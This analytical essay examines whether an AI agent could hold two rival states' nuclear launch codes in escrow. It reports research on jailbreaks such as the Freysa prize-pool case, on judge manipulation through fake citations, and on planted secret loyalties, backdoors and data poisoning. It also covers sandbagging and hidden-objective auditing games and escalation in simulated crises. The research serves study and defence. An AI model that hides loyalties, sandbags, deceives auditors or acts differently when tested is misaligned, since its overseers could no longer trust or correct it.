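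The American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), already offer a commercial AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The parties check the AI's summaries of their arguments, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award before it becomes final, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Limiting the service to these disputes avoids the problem because it excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is credible, as Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* points out. The same limit would exclude North's request, which would depend almost entirely on credibility.

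To guard against faked readings, the two states could agree in peacetime on which sensors count, inspect them together and require each device to sign its readings. They could also insist that different kinds of instrument agree, because faking a shock wave, a flash and fallout together is harder than faking any one of them.

### Why most releases could be wrongful

Even with honest evidence, most of an accurate agent's releases can be mistakes. Suppose the condition for release holds in 1 review out of 1,000, and the agent is right 99 per cent of the time whether the condition holds or not. The table shows the expected results of 100,000 reviews for this agent and for one that detects attacks equally well but gives a false alarm only once in 100,000 reviews.

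| | Number of reviews | Releases with a 1% false-alarm rate | Releases with a 1-in-100,000 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition met | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Condition not met | 99,900 | 999 | about 1 |
| Share of releases that are wrongful | | 91% | 1% |

The first agent makes 1,098 releases, of which 999 are wrongful. It is rarely wrong about any one review, but there are so many quiet ones that its few errors on them swamp the real attacks. In general, if the condition holds in a fraction *b* of reviews, the agent detects it with probability *h* and gives a false alarm with probability *f*, the wrongful share of releases is

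*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*].

By the same arithmetic, the colouring test's 83 per cent depended heavily on an easy mix of cases. The test's figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the colourings were valid and that the model approved about 8 per cent of the invalid ones. If only 1 in 1,000 had been valid, more than 99 per cent of the model's approvals would have been mistakes.

The risk from an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per review depends on how often the agent reviews the evidence. Suppose South attacks once in a century. If the agent reviews the evidence daily, it makes about 36,500 reviews, and 27 per cent of its releases will be wrongful on average. If it reviews hourly, and each review is a fresh chance of error, the figure rises to 90 per cent. Reviewing only on request would avoid reviews on days when nobody alleges an attack. But the share of reviews prompted by a real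 attack would then depend on how often North makes false requests, and North has more reason to make them the greater the advantage it would gain.

Testers would also find it hard to show that an agent had reached a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident, they would need about 300,000 cases in a row without a false alarm. They would have to invent the cases that resembled a nuclear crisis, and a state trying to deceive the agent would look for kinds of cases they had left out.

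Using several agents would do less to prevent false alarms if they made the same mistakes, as models tend to do. Kota gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 settled prediction-market questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. If two agents each gave false alarms 1 per cent of the time, correlations like these would mean that both did so about once in 145 to 190 reviews, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent. The correlation might be lower for rarer errors, but independent instruments look more useful than additional models.

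When the models voted independently, they were right 83.43 per cent of the time, only about one percentage point better than the best single model. When they debated first, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers.

### How sure the agent should be

The states can work out how much certainty to demand from the harm each mistake would do. Let *P* be the probability that the condition is met, given all the evidence. Let *R* be the harm from a wrongful release and *W* the harm from a wrongful refusal, each compared with the right decision. Releasing carries an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*R*, and withholding carries *PW*. The agent should therefore release when

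*P* > *R* / (*R* + *W*).

If a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, the threshold for release is a 50 per cent chance that an attack has happened. The threshold rises to 90 per cent if a wrongful release is nine times worse, and to 99 per cent if it is 99 times worse. After an alarm from the first agent in the table, the chance of an attack is only 9 per cent, so a release would be justified only if a wrongful refusal were at least about ten times worse than a wrongful release. After an alarm from the second agent, the chance is 99 per cent, which is enough unless a wrongful release is more than about 99 times worse than a wrongful refusal.

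North and South would put different numbers into this formula. A wrongful release of North's codes would hurt South most, and a wrongful refusal to release them would hurt North most, so South wants a high threshold and North wants a low one. Their interests reverse for South's codes. If they apply the same threshold to both deposits, each has a reason to choose a figure it could accept in either position. This works less well if one is much more exposed to attack than the other.

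The states could also change the harms. If the agent returned South's codes whenever it returned North's, a wrongful release would restore the old balance instead of leaving South disarmed, which lowers *R*. But returning both sets of codes after a real attack would rearm the attacker, which lowers *W* too, so the threshold might not fall. If remounting the warheads takes days, the agent can spend hours on the evidence without delaying North much, as long as South cannot destroy the stores in the meantime.

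All of this assumes that the agent can produce a trustworthy *P*. Kota's results are somewhat encouraging. When all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87 per cent of the time, but this covered only 47 per cent of the questions. Kota would send the rest to human arbitrators. An error rate of about 2 per cent is tolerable for bets but far too high for warheads, and the humans available to arbitrate might be officials of the two states in dispute.

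### How well AI systems judge

Models do well when they have clear rules to apply to settled facts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that had previously been given to 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, the opposite of what happened with the human judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a further experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply. AI models followed the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges varied and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

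Posner thinks this rigidity may be a weakness in a judge and compares it to the way law students reason. Depositors would mostly welcome it in an escrow agent. But across five experiments, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that some models' judgments depend on both a rule's text and its purpose, much as people's do. That would matter if South exploded a warhead high above North and wrecked its power grid without hitting a city.

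Models have done much worse on other tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models sitting the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber got 72 per cent of the facts right but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning. The agent would need to do some rule-following and some building of legal arguments from scratch. Following a rule it has been given is the easier task, which may partly explain the contrast between the tests.

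North and South would also argue back, and models' decisions depend partly on who argues better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write arguments for both sides of 15 appeals on which human judges had split, then asked models in 20 configurations to decide. Sides were assigned at random, so if a judge had ignored the quality of advocacy, each advocate would have won about half the time. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 per cent to over 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge.

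A judge should respond to good arguments, so some of this is healthy. But swapping which side came first changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, which is harder to excuse. A model that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good judge either. The least persuadable configuration, a small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, seemed to be steady partly because it was guessing or favoured one position. North and South could run every case in both orders and release only if the answers matched, though this would lead to more wrongful refusals. The state with the better AI lawyer might still have an edge.

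The best model that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with the final human vote on 89.58 per cent of 259 contested Polymarket bets. This is impressive for cases that people had already found hard, but the voters may have been wrong.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model judge gave the same verdict on a repeat trial 86 per cent of the time, while different models agreed 76 per cent of the time, so the choice of model matters a good deal. But models may agree too readily on questions without a settled answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade Thai bar-exam essays. Where the marking rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models graded in line with the majority's reading or close to it. A panel of models could therefore be almost unanimous about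 a clause on which North's and South's lawyers honestly disagreed.

Asking the agent for its reasons would be of limited help. Posner warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision, so South could receive a well-argued opinion and still not know why North got its codes.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

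These models were playing states that wanted to win, not custodians with an agreed release condition, so the results do not show that an AI escrow agent would be too quick to release. They are more relevant to how the states should test one. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure. Even so, testers who gave an agent only unhurried cases would have little idea what it would do when North claimed to have nine minutes left.

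The simulations also show how poor the evidence in a crisis can be. Accidental escalation occurred in 86 per cent of games, and the other side saw the action but not that it was accidental. The models' stated intentions matched their actions about 70 per cent of the time. If North and South used similar systems to prepare their submissions, the agent would have to expect deliberate deception as well as honest confusion.

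### Attempts to trick the agent

In November 2024 an AI agent called Freysa guarded a prize pool under instructions never to transfer it, and anyone could try to persuade it to do so. The Decoder reported that someone succeeded after 482 attempts and won the whole pool, $47,000, even though Freysa had refused well over 99 per cent of the requests.

Models have since become harder to fool in crude ways. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), model judges told to ignore claims about grading mostly did so when a text tried to steer their verdict. The accuracy of one judge, Haiku, rose from 74.6 to 88.1 per cent, apparently because it counted the attempt against the text that contained it. Fake citations worked much better, changing about 30 per cent of verdicts for every generative judge, including a strong model that reasoned at length before answering. A state that wanted to deceive the agent would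 probably do better with forged evidence than with clever commands.

Restricting the agent to two outputs doesn't prevent this, since an attacker needs only one wrong "release". It would help to accept only signed sensor readings in a fixed format, because North could not then submit rhetoric or invented documents. But as the inputs narrow, the task gets closer to one an ordinary program could do, which weakens the case for using an AI.

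Both states will want to examine the model before they trust it, but Shumailov and colleagues note that access to a model lets attackers search offline for inputs that fool it. Freysa's challengers had to make their attempts on the live agent, whereas North's engineers could make millions of attempts on their own copy and submit only the one that worked.

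## What neutrality means when the owners disagree

Suppose nobody has fooled the agent, and North and South both want it to be neutral. They may still mean different things by "neutral", and the meaning the agent follows can decide whether North gets its codes back.

### Four verdicts on one explosion

An agent might count as neutral because it is indifferent to who wins, gives each side's interests equal weight, holds each side's evidence to the same standard, or applies the agreed rules literally and ignores everything else.

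In the earlier case, a nuclear warhead explodes high above North and wrecks its power grid. South admits it had never declared the warhead and says a test went wrong. North says the explosion was the start of an attack. North submits an intercepted telephone call, South submits its test range logs, and the agent puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent.

Suppose also that the agreed condition for returning North's codes is that a South warhead has exploded on or above North's territory, and that wrongly refusing the codes would harm North twice as much as wrongly releasing them would harm South. The release threshold that minimises expected harm is then a one-third probability that the condition has been met.

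| Meaning of neutrality | Question the agent asks | When it releases | Verdict at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference to who wins, with a wish only to avoid war | Would release make war more likely? | Never, in this case | Withhold |
| Equal weight on interests | Which mistake has the greater expected harm? | Above 33% | Release |
| Equal treatment of evidence | With both sides' claims held to one standard, is an attack more likely than not? | Above 50% | Withhold |
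| Literal application of the rules | Did a South warhead explode on or above North? | At any probability | Release |

Not caring who wins doesn't determine whether an agent will return the codes. An agent that decided by coin toss would be just as indifferent, and it would return them half the time. A verdict also depends on what the agent does care about, and the table is based on the assumption that it cares about avoiding war.

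Giving both states' interests equal weight requires a common scale of harm, and each state has a reason to exaggerate its own harm. Applying the same rules of evidence to both can favour the better-equipped side. If North has forty satellites and South has four, a rule that admits only satellite images helps North. The side that loses a ruling on evidence may also blame the referee. *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* describes a quarrel over a loan in which one woman had no documents, so the mediator let her play a taped telephone call. The other woman objected and accused the mediator of bias.

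South would complain about the literal reading too, because both states wrote the clause with attacks in mind, not accidents. But South could have foreseen that reading when it signed. A custodian can sensibly combine literal rules with equal treatment of evidence, since the rules define what has to happen before the custodian acts and the evidence shows whether it did. The states would then weigh their interests against each other in advance, when they choose the rules.

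### What owners with different beliefs would choose

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how two parties with different beliefs should instruct a machine that acts for both. One of his cases was two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to share an extremely powerful AI system. He hoped that easier bargaining over a shared system would make them less likely to race to build separate ones.

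*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) repeats an earlier example in which a cake may turn out red or green. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. A robot that always splits the cake gives them 20 each. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on their payoffs cannot achieve this. It always splits the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

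Critch's theorem covers the general case. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off, by that party's own estimate, without making the other worse off. When the parties share the same beliefs, an older theorem by John Harsanyi applies, and the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs with weights that never change. When their beliefs differ, the agent should multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent then observed. For North and South, after observing *o*, it should maximise

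*w*ₙ × *P*ₙ(*o*) × *E*ₙ(*o*) + *w*ₛ × *P*ₛ(*o*) × *E*ₛ(*o*).

Here *w* is a state's starting weight, *P*(*o*) is the probability the state gave *o* at signing, and *E*(*o*) is the payoff it expects, by its own beliefs, from what the agent does next.

The probabilities enter because each state values the policy by its expected payoff when it signs. North's expected payoff is a sum over everything the agent might observe, where each term is the probability North assigns to an observation times North's payoff if the agent observes it. South's is a similar sum. The agent's conduct after observing *o* affects only the terms for *o*, so the agent should maximise those terms, with the probabilities included.

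Suppose North and South start with equal weights and forecast whether a third country will test a nuclear weapon in each of the next two years. North puts the chance at 0.8 each year and South at 0.2, and neither would revise its second forecast after seeing the first result. If the country tests both times, North's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and South's to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The ratio is 16 to 1, so North has about 94% of the total weight and South about 6%.

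| What the third country does | Probability North gave it | Probability South gave it | Weights afterwards (North : South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in both years | 0.64 | 0.04 | 94 : 6 |
| Tests in one year | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50 : 50 |
| Tests in neither | 0.04 | 0.64 | 6 : 94 |

The shift would change how the agent handled the codes, even though the tests did not involve them. Suppose that both states later agree on the probability that one has attacked the other, and that each kind of mistake does equal harm. With equal weights, the agent would return a state's codes once the probability that the other had attacked it passed 50 per cent. At 16 to 1, the threshold would be 6 per cent for returning North's codes and 94 per cent for returning South's.

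North and South could both sign this willingly, because each expects to win the bet. Each forecasts that its own weight will end up at about 76 per cent on average. The forecasts can't both be right, but neither state has to be deceived or foolish to sign.

After two tests South would see the matter differently, because by its own estimate it has lost to a 1-in-25 chance. It may think it was unlucky rather than mistaken, and it now depends on an agent that gives its interests little weight. Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after its implicit bets are settled. North and South wanted an escrow agent because they could not rely on that willingness, so the bet would recreate the commitment problem that escrow was meant to solve.

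The theorem also assumes that each state knows what the other believes and has decided not to change its mind. Rivals have reasons to lie about their beliefs, and Critch lists getting honest reports as an unsolved problem. A state would also gain by making its forecasts come true, for example by secretly helping the third country with its tests. Pareto optimality does not guarantee fairness either. As Critch points out, serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, so the states have to bargain over the starting weights.

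### Where the rules run out

The theorem concerns what an agent does, whatever goes on inside it, so it also covers a rule-bound agent, which has no weights to shift and only reads the release condition, checks the evidence and answers. If North and South bargained until neither could gain without the other losing, their rules would contain the same bets. One clause might lower the threshold for releasing North's codes after two foreign tests, and an agent that applied it literally would behave as if the weights had moved.

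If the rules contain no such clause, the reply is correct, but the states have passed up a bet that both wanted to make. In the cake example, each person gives up 7 out of a possible 27 this way. North and South should probably accept a similar loss, because their bet would be more dangerous than one over cake. A state that loses a bet over how much its survival counts may try to storm the stores.

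No set of rules covers everything, however. South might break up into two states that both claim its deposit. A cyberattack might blind North's warning satellites in a way that nobody considered when defining an attack. The agent could withhold deposits whenever the rules didn't cover a situation, but this would help whichever state gains from the other staying disarmed, even though it sounds neutral. The two states could fairly agree on this default in advance if both were equally likely to suffer from it. They would find it harder to agree if North relied on its warheads much more than South did.

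The agent could instead try to work out what the states would have agreed to if they had thought of the case. It would then again have to weigh South's interests against North's, this time with weights that came from its training rather than from negotiation. Or it could return the question to the two governments and help them settle it. It would then be acting as a mediator, and scholars disagree about whether mediators should be impartial.

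### When bias makes a mediator more credible

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) argues that bias can make a mediator more effective. His mediator only passes on information, unlike the one in the deposit game, which acts for the players. A mediator that knows more about each side's resolve than the other side does can make war less likely, but only if the parties believe what it tells them.

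Suppose South is deciding whether to give up a disputed island, and the mediator can judge better than South whether North would fight for it. A mediator who cares only about preventing war should always warn South that North will fight, because a concession removes even a 5 per cent risk of war and the mediator loses nothing. South knows this and ignores the warning. Now suppose the mediator shares South's interests, and South values the island at 1 and a war at −4. The mediator would then advise South to give up the island only if the chance of war was above 20 per cent, so South would learn something from the advice.

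Other research qualifies this argument. In the *Biased Mediation* model, parties who know little about each other accept a biased mediator as long as the bias isn't too great. Once chosen, such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one, and the size of its bias doesn't affect its success. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* notes an argument that relative bias matters most, meaning how a mediator's ties to one side compare with its ties to the other.

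Kydd's argument does not carry over to a custodian. A mediator has influence only if it is believed, so South can discount advice from a friend of North. But if a custodian favours North, it will return North's codes on weaker evidence, and knowing about the bias does not protect South from the release. The case for impartiality is therefore much stronger for a custodian than for a mediator.

Still, Kydd identifies a danger that also applies to custodians. An agent that wanted peace above all would withhold North's codes even after a real attack, as in the table of verdicts. If South expected this, the deposit would no longer deter it from attacking. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it should not be free to choose peace over the agreed terms.

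The agent might also have to reassure each side in peacetime, for example by telling South that North has not opened its stores. Kydd's argument then applies in full, because an agent that wanted calm would give this assurance whether or not it was true. To avoid this, each state could have its own adviser, and the agent could report only signed readings from the seals.

A mediator can be impartial between the parties and still harm them all. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a fictional story about a company whose AI helps governments negotiate treaties and learns to maximise how much they use it. The AI favours no government, but while it keeps settling small disputes, it makes the agreements between governments more and more complicated. The governments come to depend on it, trade declines, and wars become more frequent.

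### National leanings that researchers have measured

An agent that has to fill gaps in the rules will draw on whatever leanings it acquired in training. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such leanings in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because models' answers to direct questions about their political opinions change with the wording.

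The differences mostly followed political lines. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the model's origin and the prompt's language mattered, and models prompted in Russian were more critical of the West. If North and South signed their agreement in two languages, the same agent might judge a dispute differently in each language.

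Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Buyl and colleagues decline to call these differences bias, because they think neutrality is a cultural and ideological idea with no agreed point to measure from. The models they tested date from 2024 and graded their own descriptions, so the exact sizes of the gaps are less reliable than the overall pattern.

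Studies of foreign policy are closer to the agent's job. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared the actions that models recommended in 400 invented scenarios. The models differed most over escalation and intervention. They often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. It is hard to say whom this favours, because a state that always receives cautious advice may be safer or easier to coerce.

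*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) tested models on 109 historical events on which national accounts conflict. Given a neutral description of each event and rival American, British, Soviet or Chinese interpretations, the models favoured particular countries' accounts. Simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect, so North and South could not solve the problem by adding "be neutral" to the prompt. Some models will not discuss certain disputes. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 openly censors questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, which would make it useless as a judge of an incident there.

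The most detailed recent measurements come from *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), which used 722 UN Security Council records to test two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3), a French one (Mistral) and a Chinese one (Qwen3). In one test, the models ranked the Council's five permanent members by their contribution to an issue or their blame for it, and the researchers compared the rankings with the countries' votes. In another, the models voted on 66 rejected drafts as each country's representative, and a positive score means they made the country more supportive than it really was. In a further test, the researchers falsely told the models that a veto had blocked a resolution and asked who had cast it.

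| Country | Topics (of 7) on which models ranked it better than its votes implied | Topics on which they ranked it worse | Simulated voting score | Share of blame for the imaginary veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6–7 | 0 | +16 to +24.5 | 3–60% |
| United Kingdom | 5–6 | 0 | +13.2 to +21.3 | under 1% |
| France | 0–3 | 1–6 | +13.5 to +19 | 1–2% |
| China | 0 | 6–7 | −30 to +9.2 | 2–18% |
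| Russia | 0–2 | 1–3 | −30 to +1.8 | 37–89% |

The ranges cover the four models. Choi and colleagues conclude that models lean towards the three Western members and against China and Russia. The numbers broadly fit this conclusion, with exceptions such as GPT-4o-mini, which named the United States as the source of the imaginary veto more often than it named Russia. The veto test also requires the models to name a country, and one that often opposes drafts is a reasonable guess.

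The result for China depends heavily on what the researchers treated as unbiased. They gave a country half a point for supporting a rejected draft and subtracted a full point for opposing it, with adjustments for drafts it had helped to write. On human rights, this method ranks China first and the United States last. Many governments would dispute that ranking, and a model that departs from it may reflect what countries do outside the Council. The test does show that four models from three countries depart from the same baseline in the same direction. All four are small or dated by the standards of October 2026, so an agent built today might score very differently.

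Choi and colleagues measured bias as the gap between how a country behaves and how a model portrays it, and rejected measuring it as a departure from equal treatment. North and South would have to make the same choice. If South has faked sensor readings before, an agent that is faithful to the record should trust South's next reading less, but an agent that treats both states alike should not. The states could settle this in advance by listing, in the agreed log of past requests, which past conduct may count against a depositor.

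### Whether joint training would help

Some people hope that rivals could remove these leanings by training the agent together. No rivals have tried it, so the evidence is indirect. As a first approximation, suppose that North's own model leans towards North by *c* + *d* and South's own model leans towards North by *c* − *d*, where *c* is a leaning that both models share and *d* is the part that pulls them apart. Averaging the two gives

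½[(*c* + *d*) + (*c* − *d*)] = *c*.

When rival states' models are mixed, their opposing leanings cancel, but any leaning they share remains. In Choi and colleagues' ranking tests, even the Chinese model placed China lower than the baseline did, so mixing it with the other three models would not have removed that gap. A shared leaning might come from the text that all developers use. If most of that text took North's view of the world, South would gain little from joint training.

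An average near zero can also be misleading. On the simulated votes, the four models' scores for China were −30, +9.2, +4 and +7. Their average is about −2.5, but every individual score was further from zero. The midpoint between two governments' positions isn't necessarily right either. If North says the explosion was an attack and South says it was an accident, the agent has to find out which it was.

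Training on both North's and South's material might not even average their views. Buyl and colleagues found that a single model's assessments change with the language of the prompt, so a jointly trained agent might take the view of whichever state's language it is reading. Joint training would also give each state a chance to plant a hidden loyalty.

The states could test for some of this by swapping their names throughout a case file, translating it into both languages and checking whether the agent's verdict depends only on the facts. The swap works well for invented incidents but less well for real ones, because a model may identify the countries from the location of an explosion or the design of a missile. When Salnikov and colleagues swapped the labels on historical events, the models sometimes detected that something was wrong and sometimes showed stronger biases.

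## Checking that the agent is the one both sides agreed to

North and South could agree on every clause and still end up with the wrong machine in the vault. To prevent this, they would have to confirm that they had examined the same training data and code, that the training run had used them, that the finished model had no hidden loyalty, that this model was the one running in the vault, and that its hardware had not been compromised. If any one of these checks failed, the others would not be enough. Even an excellent audit would not protect North if South swapped in another model the night before the deposits arrived.

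Nobody has put an AI system through the whole sequence. Researchers have demonstrated parts of it, mostly on small models and not against an opponent with a government's resources.

### Agreed data and code

Two states can easily check that they hold identical files. Each runs its copy through a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. North and South could then compare fingerprints over the telephone. Changing one comma in a file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to construct two files with the same fingerprint.

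Matching fingerprints do not show that the files are harmless. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a paper on mathematical proofs that a training run followed agreed rules, calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. A person would need thousands of years to read a large model's training text, so the states would have to use other AI models to read it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested such a reader in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They made models that were secretly loyal to a particular politician, then asked a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When one in eight training conversations was planted, five of the seven that received the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three that received the highest rating was. These samples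 are tiny. The first should have contained about a dozen planted conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation.

Reading a sample would not be enough against a saboteur who planted fewer documents. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier finding that around 250 documents could plant a simpler kind of trigger in a model. Suppose 250 such documents lie among 10 million and the states read a random 1 per cent. Even a reader that recognised every planted document it saw would have a 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, chance of finding none. If it recognised only half of those it saw, the chance would be 29 per cent. The states should therefore read everything, and each should use its own model, since a shared reader might have a loyalty too. Even this could fail, because a more sophisticated attacker might craft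 data that escapes monitoring altogether, as Lamerton and Roger warn.

Each state could presumably veto documents it distrusted, which would give it another way to bias the agent. South could object to every account of its past treaty violations, and the agent would then learn a flattering version of South's record. The states would also have to decide whether to start from an existing model. If they did, they would inherit whatever its developer had put into it, and the agreed data would account for only the last part of the training. Training a new model from scratch avoids this but costs far more.

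### A training run that used them

Agreeing on the training data is useless if South runs the training and secretly uses other data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier that certain data produced a certain model. In one of the paper's methods, the trainer commits beforehand to the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, so it cannot try many seeds and keep a convenient one. Another method works because models temporarily do better on examples they have just seen. If a snapshot from the middle of the run does no better on the data the trainer claims to have just used, the claim is probably false. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of cheating attempts, including every known attack from earlier work on a related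 problem.

A verifier can also repeat part of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes re-running the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring snapshots to see whether the later one comes out as declared. If South has falsified a fraction *k* of the segments and North re-runs *n* of them, North catches it with a probability of roughly

1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and North repeats 10. If South falsified 100 segments, North has a 65 per cent chance of catching it. If South falsified only one, the chance is 1 per cent. A company checking a competitor might accept that, but North and South could repeat the entire run. That would double the computing bill, a modest cost when the agent will control 2,000 warheads. They would have to allow for small discrepancies, because different chips round numbers differently and the results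 of two correct runs gradually diverge. Comparing results after each short segment would keep these differences small.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, so much of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the 2023 protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models now rely on heavily. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that verifiers might instead check how the model generated the data, but reports few experimental tests of these methods. It also warns that a program might appear to train a model while actually copying in weights prepared elsewhere. North's engineers could look for this by reading the training code, which is far shorter than the data.

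The 2023 protocol also requires the trainer to show the verifier its data, code and weights. Rival companies would object to this, but North and South would expect to share because they would be building the agent together. However, a copy of the weights would help either state find inputs that fool the agent, so both need to inspect the model without being able to keep a copy. One solution is to train and check the agent in a data centre that neither state can copy from. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this sort of mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

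### No hidden loyalty in the result

If the data or the run might have been bad, the states have to check the model itself for damage. The best-known test of whether people can do this is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues held in 2025. Four human teams investigated a model that exploited flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training, and that hid this objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question it.

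The result is encouraging for North and South, who would both have full access, but it comes from only one model and four teams. The 2025 replication built an open copy of the concealing model and found it harder to audit than the original. Two ways of questioning that had sometimes worked in the original game revealed almost nothing about the copy. Looking inside the model produced one promising signal, though the researchers do not know whether it would have led an audit team to the answer.

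Later audits have gone worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which auditors had to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities on tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three that were not. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

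The false accusations matter as much as the misses. If North's auditors wrongly reported that South had corrupted the agent, the deal might collapse over an accident of training. However, this game was deliberately hard, because the opposing team had given the innocent models odd habits to confuse the auditors. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one team of auditors and so few models cannot establish a general detection rate.

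In a larger study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An AI agent acting as auditor had ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Tools for examining a model's inner workings helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools for questioning it.

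A stronger auditor would probably beat these figures, because this one ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. But it knew that every model was hiding something, which North would not know. Repeating the audit would make the right answer more likely to appear, but ten runs could produce 100 guesses, and North would have to investigate them all.

Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models are even closer to what North fears. When the auditors did not know which politician the models favoured, fixed sets of questions never exposed the loyalty in 30 attempts for each method and model, even if the auditors knew the circumstances in which it would appear. Once they knew the politician's name, no method's success rate exceeded 17 per cent. The researchers did not try methods that look inside the model, which might do better.

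North would have an advantage over the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. It can guess that a planted loyalty would favour South, and it knows roughly when the loyalty would matter, which is when someone asks for a release. In the experiments, swapping in other politicians' names helped to confirm whom the model favoured, but only when the auditors already knew both the name and the circumstances. This supports swapping North and South throughout a test case, provided the test happens to include the detail that triggers the loyalty. There are fewer such details to search for in an agent with one narrow job than in a general assistant, but still far too many to try them all.

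Any testing programme has two further limits. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a trainer can give some kinds of model a planted behaviour that no efficient test will find. Taylor and colleagues note that models can also behave differently when they detect a test. An agent that behaves well in testing may therefore not do so in a crisis.

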